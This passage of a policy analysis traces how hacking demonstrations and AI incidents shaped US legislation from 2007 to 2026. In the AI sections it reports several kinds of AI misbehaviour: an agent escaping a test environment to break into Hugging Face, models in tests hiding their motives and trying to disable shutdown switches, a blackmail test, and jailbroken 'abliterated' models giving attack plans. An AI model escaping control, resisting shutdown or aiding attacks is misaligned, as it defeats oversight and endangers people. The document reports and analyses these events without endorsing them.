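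Kelliher also said that FERC's powers were inadequate. It could approve a standard that NERC proposed or send it back, but not rewrite it, and the latest security standards had taken about three years to develop. The process was public, so using it would have revealed the flaw to attackers.

The House tried to fill the gap with the GRID Act, which would have given FERC 180 days to order protection against Aurora. Members had attended a top secret briefing on the flaw, and the committee approved the bill by 47 votes to 0, according to the Congressional Record's *Grid Reliability and Infrastructure Defense Act* (2010). The House passed it by voice vote in June 2010, but it stalled in the Senate (Patel, in *New House, Senate Bills Allow FERC To Protect Grid From Threats*). That autumn NERC required about 1,900 companies and other grid users to report every six months until they had dealt with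 the flaw.

In December 2015 Congress let the Secretary of Energy order emergency measures when the president declares a grid emergency. The provision was part of a 1,300-page transport bill, according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman. It did not include the GRID Act's power to order repairs before an emergency. Congress passed it nearly nine years after the test and two years after gunmen damaged a Californian substation, so the test was at most one of the reasons.

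### Two car hacks, one regulator

In July 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely took over a Jeep while a magazine reporter drove it on a highway in St Louis. They turned on the windscreen wipers and cut the engine, PBS News Hour reports. On 21 July, the day the story appeared, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Fiat Chrysler for a safety recall, and two days later the company agreed to recall 1.4 million vehicles. UCSD CSE's *Five Years On, Car Hacking Research Still Triggering Alarms* (2015) calls it the first recall by a carmaker over a cybersecurity problem.

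NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015) lists no complaints, crashes or injuries, and the only evidence it lists is the public demonstration. Fiat Chrysler denied that the flaw was legally a defect and said it was acting from "an abundance of caution". According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017), the company had fixed almost 99 per cent of the recalled vehicles by July 2017.

But the company had known about the flaw for eighteen months. According to FCA US's (2015) own chronology, a hired tester found it in January 2014, new vehicles got improvements starting that July, and a software update for the rest was out five days before the story appeared. The recall could be quick because the repair already existed. Fiat Chrysler also had little to gain from another fight with NHTSA. It was in trouble with the agency over earlier recalls and faced a record $105 million penalty at about the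 same time, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible*.

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the SPY Car Act, which would have set federal security standards for cars, on the day the story appeared. They introduced it again in 2017 and 2019. Each time the Senate referred it to a committee and took no further action, according to ProPublica's *Bills Similar to S.680 in Other Congresses* and a companion list. NHTSA published voluntary guidance instead. The senators later called its approach "dangerously reactive", according to Transport Topics, because recalls deal only with flaws already found.

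An earlier hack of a General Motors car is the best comparison in the set because the regulator and its powers were the same. Researchers from universities in San Diego and Seattle found they could control almost everything except the steering in a 2009 Chevrolet Impala by phone. They told General Motors and NHTSA privately in spring 2010 and did not name the car in public. There was no recall, and the company took nearly five years to protect its vehicles fully, according to WIRED.

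Miller said that he and Valasek staged "this big to-do" because the academics' quieter approach had not had the impact they wanted. Stefan Savage, who led the San Diego team, replied that publicity in 2010 might have helped criminals when General Motors had no means of protecting drivers. Both could be right. Publicity seems to have made a difference, but General Motors also had no quick way to update its cars in 2010, and one pair of cases isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

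### Voting machines in three states

In 2007 Debra Bowen, California's new secretary of state, hired University of California computer scientists to attack the state's voting machines. They got past the security of all three systems they tested. On 3 August, about a week after the first reports came out, Bowen withdrew her approval of all three and then allowed them back under strict conditions. She limited two makers' touchscreens to one per polling place, mainly for disabled voters.

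Bowen had the power to do this and had campaigned on the issue. She also had a deadline, since state law required six months' notice and the presidential primary was in February. She had ordered the demonstration to help her make a decision, a nearly pure case of instrumental use of evidence.

In July 2017, hackers at the DEF CON convention in Las Vegas broke into voting machines. Virginia election officials then asked the state's technology agency to examine the paperless touchscreen machines still in use. On 8 September, two months before the election for governor, the State Board of Elections withdrew approval from all of them. The legislature had already decided to phase out these machines by 2020, so the board was bringing forward a planned change.

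Georgia does not fit this pattern well. Its secretary of state could also withdraw approval of voting machines, and the state used touchscreens from Diebold, one of the makers whose systems Bowen restricted. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University published flaws in Diebold's software in 2003, and a Princeton team showed in 2006 that someone with a minute alone with a machine could install a program that stole votes. Georgia still kept the machines until a federal judge barred them from elections after 2019.

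Congress gave states $380 million for election security in 2018, largely because of Russian interference in the 2016 election. In 2019, the House passed a bill requiring paper ballots, but the Senate never voted on it.

### Pacemakers, pumps and a spending bill

Demonstrations on medical devices took longest to lead to a law. In 2008 a team of academics used radio signals to make an implantable defibrillator deliver a shock from a few centimetres away, though the device was not in a patient. In 2011 Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with diabetes, showed a hackers' conference how to change the settings on his own insulin pump. Two members of Congress then asked the GAO to investigate, and in 2012 it recommended that the FDA pay more attention to deliberate attacks.

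The FDA published advice for manufacturers in 2014. In July 2015 it urged hospitals for the first time to stop using a device because of a security flaw, in this case a model of infusion pump. In 2017 it approved a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers, after an investment firm publicised flaws in the manufacturer's products while betting against its shares.

In December 2022, more than fourteen years after the defibrillator experiment, Congress required makers of internet-capable medical devices to show the FDA how they will find and repair security flaws as a condition of approval. The provision took up a few pages of a huge spending law. By then criminals had repeatedly shut down hospital computers for ransom, and those attacks probably did as much to get the provision passed as the demonstrations did.

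The FDA could have acted sooner. It already judged whether devices were safe before approving them and had asked companies about security for years, though it wanted explicit authority to require it.

### Bird flu in ferrets

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier described his work at a conference that September. The researchers saw their results as a warning that the virus could cause a human pandemic, but many critics thought the experiments themselves were dangerous.

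The US government had paid for the work, so it could impose controls without a new law. In December 2011 its biosecurity advisers asked two journals to leave out key details, but they dropped the request in March 2012 after reviewing revised papers. That month the government also ordered its agencies to review similar research. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing, under rules written for weapons technology.

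The White House did not pause new funding for the riskiest experiments until October 2014, three years after Fouchier's talk. A few months before the pause, federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples and found forgotten vials of smallpox, and these accidents explain the timing better than the ferret experiments do. In December 2017 the health department replaced the pause with a framework for reviewing such projects before funding them. Congress passed no law on these experiments in those years. It did ban some funding for research on dangerous pathogens in countries such as China, in the same 2022 spending law as the medical device rules, but only after Covid-19.

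### Forty thousand toxic molecules

In March 2022 Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues published an experiment with an AI system that Ekins's company used to look for new drugs. The system normally penalised molecules it predicted would be toxic. For a conference organised by a Swiss government laboratory, the researchers reversed this and rewarded toxicity. In under six hours the system proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX and many new ones it predicted would be deadlier.

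The researchers made none of the 40,000 molecules the tool proposed, so nobody knows how many would work as predicted or how hard they would be to produce. The paper showed that a drug-discovery tool could be repurposed to design toxic molecules with little effort, which is a smaller claim than "AI invented 40,000 chemical weapons".

The Swiss laboratory had invited the work, but no regulation or law seems to have come from it. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to assess whether AI could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The order did not mention the paper, and by then officials were mostly worried about chatbots. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The hypothesis predicts inaction here because no regulator licenses software that designs molecules, but the paper's technical subject or the absence of a victim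 could explain the inaction just as easily.

### How well existing powers explain the speed

| Demonstration | What officials did with powers they had | Time taken | What legislators did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, 2007 | NERC required progress reports | Over 3 years | Emergency powers, 2015 |
| California voting machines, 2007 | Withdrew approval | About a week | Nothing needed |
| Defibrillator, 2008 | Urged hospitals to drop one pump | 7 years | Security rules, 2022 |
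| General Motors car, 2010 | No recall | – | Nothing |
| Ferret experiments, 2011 | Ordered reviews, then paused funding | 6 months, 3 years | Nothing until 2022 |
| Jeep, 2015 | Obtained a recall | 2 days | Bills died in committee |
| Virginia voting machines, 2017 | Withdrew approval | 6 weeks | Had already set an end date |
| Toxic molecules, 2022 | Nothing traceable | – | Nothing |

The fastest responses all came from officials who could already act without a new law, but having that power did not make quick action likely. NHTSA had the same powers over General Motors as over Fiat Chrysler, Georgia could have done what California did, and the FDA took seven years to warn hospitals about a pump.

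The quick cases also all had a remedy available. Fiat Chrysler had written its update, and Californian and Virginian voters could mark paper ballots. General Motors had no easy way to reach its cars, and power companies didn't know exactly what to install. A regulator who can order a cheap repair risks much less than one who has to shut something down. This explanation comes from these cases, though, so they can't also test it.

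It is also hard to classify whether an agency had the "power to act." Kelliher acknowledged that FERC could have told NERC to propose an Aurora standard within 60 days, but he thought this would be too slow and too public. He was also asking Congress to give FERC more power, so he had a reason to stress the limits of the power it had. A fair test would have someone classify each agency's powers from the statutes without knowing what the agency did next.

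The claim about slow legislation is safer but less informative. Most bills in Congress fail, so the SPY Car Act would probably have failed even if the Jeep demonstration had persuaded every senator who saw it. The federal provisions that did pass were part of a transport bill and a spending bill that were going to pass anyway, just as the charge on data centres later became law as part of a permitting bill.

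### The demonstrations nobody remembers

These cases are well known largely because something happened afterwards, which makes demonstrations look more effective than they are. Suppose researchers stage 200 demonstrations and 20 lead to official action. If writers remember 18 of those 20 but only 9 of the other 180, two-thirds of the remembered cases will be successes, although the true rate is one in ten.

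Some demonstrations had little apparent effect on policy. In 2013 Hugo Teso, a security consultant and pilot, told a conference in Amsterdam that he could take over an airliner's navigation system with a phone. The Federal Aviation Administration replied that his method would not work on certified aircraft equipment, and the matter went no further. In 2014 University of Michigan researchers, with a road agency's permission, showed that they could control nearly 100 networked traffic lights in a Michigan town. No federal rule seems to have followed.

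Inaction is sometimes the right response to a demonstration. If the aviation regulator was right, Teso's demonstration didn't call for action, but the traffic lights had a real weakness that somebody needed to fix. Counting how many demonstrations led to action therefore doesn't show how many warranted it.

Nobody seems to have followed up every talk at a hackers' conference in a given year to see which led to a recall, a rule or a bill. The conferences publish their programmes, so a researcher could start from the full list instead of the famous cases. Until then, the success rate is unknown, and it is probably much lower than the table suggests.

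## AI demonstrations and incidents before Congress and the states, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, members of Congress have heard software imitate a senator, typed questions into a chatbot that plans terrorist attacks, and learned that AI agents broke into another company's computers. By early December 2026, Congress had passed a law on sexual images made with AI, but none regulating the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Three states had passed laws on frontier models.

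### Staged demonstrations

On 16 May 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing with a recording that sounded like him. Software trained on his floor speeches had produced the voice, and ChatGPT had written the words. Blumenthal asked the audience to imagine that the recording had endorsed a Ukrainian surrender. One witness, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, proposed that a government agency license the most powerful models.

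That September Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that included licensing. Two years later they introduced a narrower bill to have the government test advanced models. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that they were still asking for a vote on it in September 2026. The recording probably helped the hearing get on the news, but the bill does not address cloned voices. In 2024 and again in 2025, other senators introduced a bill against unauthorised copies of people's voices.

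The use of a cloned voice in a real election got a faster response. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Less than three weeks later, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an existing law on automated calls covered AI-generated voices. The commission already had the authority to make this ruling and had been studying the question since the previous autumn.

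In June 2025, Representative Dunn asked about the blackmail test at a hearing on competition with China. His question doesn't seem to have led to a bill. The bill that the committee's leaders introduced that day would bar federal agencies from using Chinese AI models.

The National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), which the Department of Homeland Security funds at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, gave the most elaborate demonstrations. On 22 April 2026 it let House members question AI models behind closed doors. Some were "abliterated", meaning that someone had disabled their ability to refuse. The House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026), which reprints Politico's report, describes one of NCITE's comparisons, in which researchers asked an ordinary model and an abliterated one to plan an attack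 on the celebrations of America's 250th anniversary. The ordinary model refused and the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions.

Andrew Garbarino, the committee's Republican chairman, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Representative August Pfluger called what he had seen "very scary" and said AI needed guardrails, according to Anews' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026).

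The committee invited the researchers back on 1 September. An aide asked a chatbot for an attack plan and then whether to carry it out, and it answered "Yes, you should" (NCITE, 2026). Representative Don Bacon had not known that such models existed. Pedro Allende, a Homeland Security under secretary, said that letting a member of Congress type the question was "irreplaceable" compared with a briefing paper.

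The demonstrations showed that these models answer dangerous questions. The published accounts mention no check on whether the plans would work or went beyond what a search engine would find. They also don't say how many Democratic members attended. The April session was officially bipartisan, but every member they name is a Republican.

The larger difficulty was that the main AI safety bills of that summer didn't fit the danger. The bills apply to companies that develop the largest models, but anyone can download an abliterated model free and run it on a home computer, where an order to shut the model down can't reach it. NCITE counts more than 5,000 abliterated models, up from none in 2023.

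In May 2026 Anthropic gave Garbarino's committee a live demonstration of Mythos, a model it had released only to selected customers because of its hacking ability. Garbarino said that Anthropic told the model to find a weakness in a bank and empty the accounts, presumably in a mock system, and that it did. The model could also find and fix the weakness. He concluded that "we need to act soon", mainly by giving defenders access to such models. He also wanted testing and guardrails, but did not want AI development to slow down (House Homeland Security Committee's *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed* (2026)).

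This was a reasonable lesson, and it also suited a company with a product to sell. In July, members of two House committees played a war game in which an AI agent simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American railways, ports and utilities. Representative Michael McCaul, who led the participating members, said afterwards that it was time for the United States to gain a decisive lead in AI, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

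Members could be just as alarmed without a demonstration. At a House Oversight subcommittee's roundtable in April, Representative Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one company's use of AI in its factories to Star Trek and asked how districts could attract AI firms (AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026)).

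### The Hugging Face breach and the bills around it

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code, disclosed that someone it had not yet identified had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI announced that one of its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, and that OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off for the test. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives these dates.

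Several bills were in circulation by the end of the year.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do | Furthest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Set up a federal programme to assess advanced models | Introduced, 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Require risk plans, incident reports and outside audits | In a House committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Let Homeland Security order a model slowed or shut down | Introduced, July 2026 |
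| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy (R) | Require a shutdown switch that the company controls | One senator blocked it |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Warner (D) | Set safety requirements for AI | One senator blocked it |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) | Require published safety frameworks, with fines | Outline only |

The AI Kill Switch Act has the clearest link to the breach. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI's announcement, and Lieu cited the hack as a reason for it. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI and would generally apply to models developed with at least $100 million of computing. A model could trigger it by hiding its abilities, evading a shutdown order, escaping control, or causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Fines could reach $20 million a day (Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’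 bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026)).

Two days is very little time to write all this, so the sponsors had probably started before the breach. Moran had introduced a bill on incident reporting in June.

A kill switch might not have stopped the breach. A shutdown order helps only once somebody knows which model is misbehaving, and Hugging Face publicly disclosed the breach before it knew that an OpenAI model was responsible. The bill's reporting rules address that problem better. Semafor also objected that models in tests have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable such switches. Laboratory results can therefore support a bill's aim while casting doubt on its method.

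A bill's introduction date is weak evidence of what prompted it. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, the same day as the kill switch bill, so a count of AI bills before and after the breach would attribute both to the breach. But the FRONTIER Act came out of a broader draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026), which Obernolte and Trahan had published on 4 June, six weeks before the breach became public (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

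The draft ran to 269 pages and would have gone to as many as eight committees, so its authors split it into 11 bills. In July the House Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it, which covered research and training. The FRONTIER Act, which would bind AI companies, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and in mid-September Obernolte was still hoping for a November hearing, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). That week 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards, but Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act before the election.

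In the Senate, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders in September that hacks by swarms of agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. Their bill was a year old by then, so the incidents gave them a new argument for it. Solender reports that several other bipartisan efforts began nearly two months after the breach, in the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about the companies' products. The warnings may have mattered more than the breach, or the breach may have made people listen to them.

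John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent. He had told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill would be impossible before the midterm elections. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, saying the requirement was open-ended and asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Anews reports that Paul instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, and that Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay.

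On 29 September Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for unanimous consent for his AI safety bill, and Ted Cruz of Texas objected (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Cruz chairs the Senate Commerce Committee and had been negotiating a different AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The same day, both said their talks were at a standstill and the committee would not act before the election. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that he was "frustrated". He may have objected to Warner's bill on its merits or to protect his own. Either way, his objection does not show how the other 99 senators would have voted.

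President Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI that same day. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the findings (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On 3 December they agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

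Senators who opposed legislation could point to the accord, and supporters could attack it. At a hearing on 30 September called "Rogue AI", Blumenthal said that companies could stop feeling "morally bound" by it. Hawley, who chaired the hearing, wanted AI developers to face the same liability as makers of other faulty products. Chris Painter, the president of the evaluator METR, asked for more public reporting of incidents, and several senators agreed. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

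### Victims with names

In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used AI to make fake nude pictures of her and posted them on Snapchat. Her family spent months trying to get them removed. Ted Cruz, her senator, said that Snapchat took them down only after his office called. In 2024 he and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act. The act makes publishing intimate images of people without their consent a crime, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request.

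The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent in February 2025. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April, and Trump signed it in May. Burlison cast one of the two votes against it.

Berry's story suited the bill because it had a clear victim, a clear wrong and a delay that the 48-hour rule would have prevented. But the bill had other advantages. Melania Trump campaigned for it, the president praised it in a speech to Congress, and Meta, Google, Microsoft and Snap supported it. The main opponents were civil liberties groups, who warned that platforms would delete lawful material to be safe. Few members wanted to explain a vote against it to their constituents.

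The DEFIANCE Act, which would let people sue over fake sexual images of themselves, also had a strong case but got less far. In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, were producing such images of real women and children on the social network X, at an estimated peak of more than 6,700 sexualised images an hour. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the Senate passed the bill unanimously that month and sent it to the House.

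They credit the Grok scandal, and it probably explains the speed. But senators were already willing to pass the bill, since they had unanimously passed a version in 2024 that died in the House.

Sewell Setzer, 14, of Florida, killed himself in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. Adam Raine, 16, of California, killed himself in 2025 after talking to ChatGPT about suicide. Their parents sued the companies and testified in the US Senate, and Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to keep AI companions away from minors. California acted before Congress, enacting a law in October 2025 that requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide.

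On the same day, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill that would have barred companies from offering children chatbots that might foreseeably harm them in certain ways. He said it could amount to a ban. Both bills followed the same deaths, so the deaths can't explain why he signed one and vetoed the other. The companies had fought the stronger bill much harder, and Newsom's objection to its breadth may also have been sincere. In September 2026 he signed Adam's Law, which adds parental controls and outside audits of child safety.

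### The vote of 99 to 1

In May 2025 the US House passed a large tax and spending bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known about the ban and would have voted no. The bill passed 215 to 214, so she could have defeated it, though party leaders would probably have dropped the ban to keep her vote. Her case fits James Curry's account of members who depend on their leaders' summaries.

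On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had first agreed with Cruz to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws on child safety and artists' voices. Tennessee had passed a law against cloning musicians' voices in 2024. Blackburn then abandoned the deal, saying it would still let technology companies exploit children, creators and conservatives.

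Other opponents stressed the rights of states. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had written against the ban. Greene came closest to an argument about dangerous models when she said that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. None of them cited a laboratory test in these statements.

Senators agreed less than the tally suggests. Cruz had championed the ban but voted to remove it, blaming outside groups for ruining the compromise. Once the ban was clearly going to fail, senators had nothing to gain by voting for it. The vote shows that a majority would not accept that version of the ban, but it is weak evidence of how many senators want states to regulate AI.

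In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would override state rules on developers' risk reports, audits and incident reports.

### State laws on frontier AI

California's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but said the bill was not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He then asked a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to advise him.

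Their June 2025 report said that, even since the group's March draft, evidence had grown that models could help novices with weapons and that developers could lose control of their models. Newsom signed SB 53 that September. The law cites the group's work and requires large developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

This may be the best example of test results contributing to an AI law. They reached Governor Newsom through experts he had chosen, in answer to a question he had asked, while the legislature was considering a bill. But SB 53 was much milder than SB 1047. It dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, and Anthropic endorsed it. Newsom might have signed the milder bill in 2024 without any report.

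New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. She justified signing it by saying that it built on California's example and that the federal government had failed to act. By September 2026 Illinois also had a frontier law, according to Saxena. That month California added rules for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering auditors.

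In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, proposed a bill requiring public safety plans and incident reports from the largest AI developers, and a House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader that the bill was "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, and he told a panel that he plans to reintroduce the bill (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

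In May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over Colorado's 2024 AI law, the state replaced it with a weaker one. No court had ruled yet (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

### The defence bill and the new Congress

The annual defence bill was the most likely way for AI rules to pass before the end of 2026. The House version passed 216 to 212 in July and would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon. Senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The exemption became more pressing in September, when four subscribers sued AI companies, claiming that their promises to slow down together broke antitrust law.

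Three bills to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China advanced further in December than any other AI measures. In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had admitted to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese agent. By 4 December, every congressional leader whose approval was needed had agreed to attach the bills to the final text, which had not yet been released. A year earlier, Nvidia had led a successful effort, with White House support, to remove a similar measure (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

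The scandal embarrassed the measures' main opponent when the bills were already written and a bill that passes every year was about to be finalised. It gave members no new information about what the chips can do, but no laboratory test or hack had come at such a convenient time.

In the November elections, Democrats won at least 259 House seats, against 173 for Republicans, and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate. That majority is four senators short of the 60 needed to end debate, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. More than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice, Lau and colleagues report.

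Trahan used the new balance to rewrite the FRONTIER Act. Under the version she summarized on 19 November, states could keep laws stronger than the federal one, and companies would have to disclose and audit work in which AI systems help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she might go ahead without him. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI committee because it would take subjects away from their own committees.

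On 2 December the House Oversight Committee held a hearing on the year's agent hacks. Frost, who had doubted Congress in April, now said that AI companies must secure their own systems. Burlison wanted to know where existing laws, including the main anti-hacking statute, fell short before considering new ones. According to CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026), that statute generally requires somebody to have intended the break-in, but in many of these cases nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit, answered that people had designed the test environments and supervised the runs, so the law could hold them to a standard of reasonable care.

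### The cases and their other causes

Three other causes recur across these cases. Trump supported the Take It Down Act and called AI risk a hoax, so his position distinguishes the federal bill that passed from those that failed about as well as the type of evidence does. Companies accepted or endorsed the Take It Down Act and SB 53, and they signed the accord. The autumn 2026 election campaign made senators keen to propose AI bills and party leaders reluctant to give the other side a success, as with the data centre vote.

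Senators Cruz and Klobuchar passed a law about named victims in 2025 but could not agree on a safety bill in 2026. Differences between sponsors can't explain that contrast, but the president's position, the companies' attitudes and the election still could.

| Case | Type of evidence | Furthest step by early December 2026 | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal's cloned voice, 2023 | Demonstration | Bill on testing models, two years later | ChatGPT was already famous |
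| Calls in Biden's voice, 2024 | Incident | Federal agency ruling | The agency had the power and was already studying the issue |
| Blackmail test at a House hearing, 2025 | Demonstration | Questions to a witness | The hearing was about China |
| Models without safeguards, 2026 | Demonstration | A second showing | Publicity about Mythos in the same month |
| Mythos demonstration and war game, 2026 | Demonstration | Calls for action | Anthropic's commercial interest, rivalry with China |
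| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Incident | New bills, a Senate hearing, two blocked requests | Earlier drafts, insiders' warnings, the election, Trump's opposition |
| Take It Down Act, 2025 | Named victims | Federal law | Support from the Trumps and the platforms |
| DEFIANCE Act, 2026 | Many victims | Passed by the Senate | The Senate had already passed it in 2024 |
| Chatbots and children, 2025–26 | Named victims | Laws in California | Lawsuits, a milder text than the vetoed bill |
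| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Mostly arguments about children, artists and states' rights | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 | Governors' opposition, senators joining the winning side |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, 2025 | Expert report in California | State laws | Weaker texts, company support, federal inaction |
| Chip sales to China, 2026 | Personal scandal | Cleared for the defence bill | Finished bills, a bill that passes every year |

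## When an AI demonstration changes votes and when it only draws attention

No published experiment has tested AI risk demonstrations on legislators' votes, so any claim about when one would change a vote must rest on experiments with other messages, such as phone calls and briefings, and on cases with several causes. This evidence suggests six conditions that would make a changed vote more likely.

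| Condition | Why it would matter | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A bill is ready and near the floor | A worried member can act before the worry fades | Cases, such as the 1990 oil spill law |
| Undecided members are pivotal | A convert changes the result only if the count is close | Arithmetic |
| Constituents or colleagues also press | A member learns that others care how she votes | Small experiments in US state legislatures |
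| A trusted messenger vouches for the result | She can't check the test herself | Experiments on the use of research, not on votes |
| Party leaders have not taken a side | She can accept the result without defying anyone | Danish experiments on reading figures, US cases on bills |
| The harm has a recognisable victim | Opponents find a no vote hard to explain | Cases, with experiments pointing both ways |

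Pressure from constituents has the best experimental support, but general polls are a poor guide to it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. In a September poll cited in WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The callers in the Michigan experiment asked legislators to support one particular bill, whereas a member could respond to these polls by restricting data centres and doing nothing about dangerous models.

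A credible messenger can get senators to start negotiating a bill without getting them to agree on one. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, began working on an AI safety bill largely because Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned over his fears about AI, according to people who spoke to Semafor (cited in LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). He had given up his job, so senators had reason to take his warning seriously. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that they might introduce the bill within a week, but by 29 September the talks had stalled.

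The evidence on victims' stories is the most mixed. A story about one boy made US state legislators argue back, yet legislatures keep passing child safety laws. According to the Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul, who was running for re-election, signed a law on 28 October that bans a dozen kinds of chatbot behaviour with children. These include claiming to be a real person with emotions and encouraging secrecy. A parent can describe each of those harms to a legislator, whereas the executive in the blackmail experiment was fictional.

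Legislators can still disagree about what a law should say even when the victims are sympathetic. In August a US Senate committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act, but the House had passed its own version and the two chambers still had to reconcile them (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

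A demonstration can make less difference when other conditions already favor a bill. If the president and both parties' leaders campaign for the bill, it will probably pass with or without a demonstration. If they oppose it, the demonstration has to win votes against their influence. A demonstration is most likely to change the outcome when the leaders are neutral and the vote is expected to be close.

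### A bill with 55 supporters

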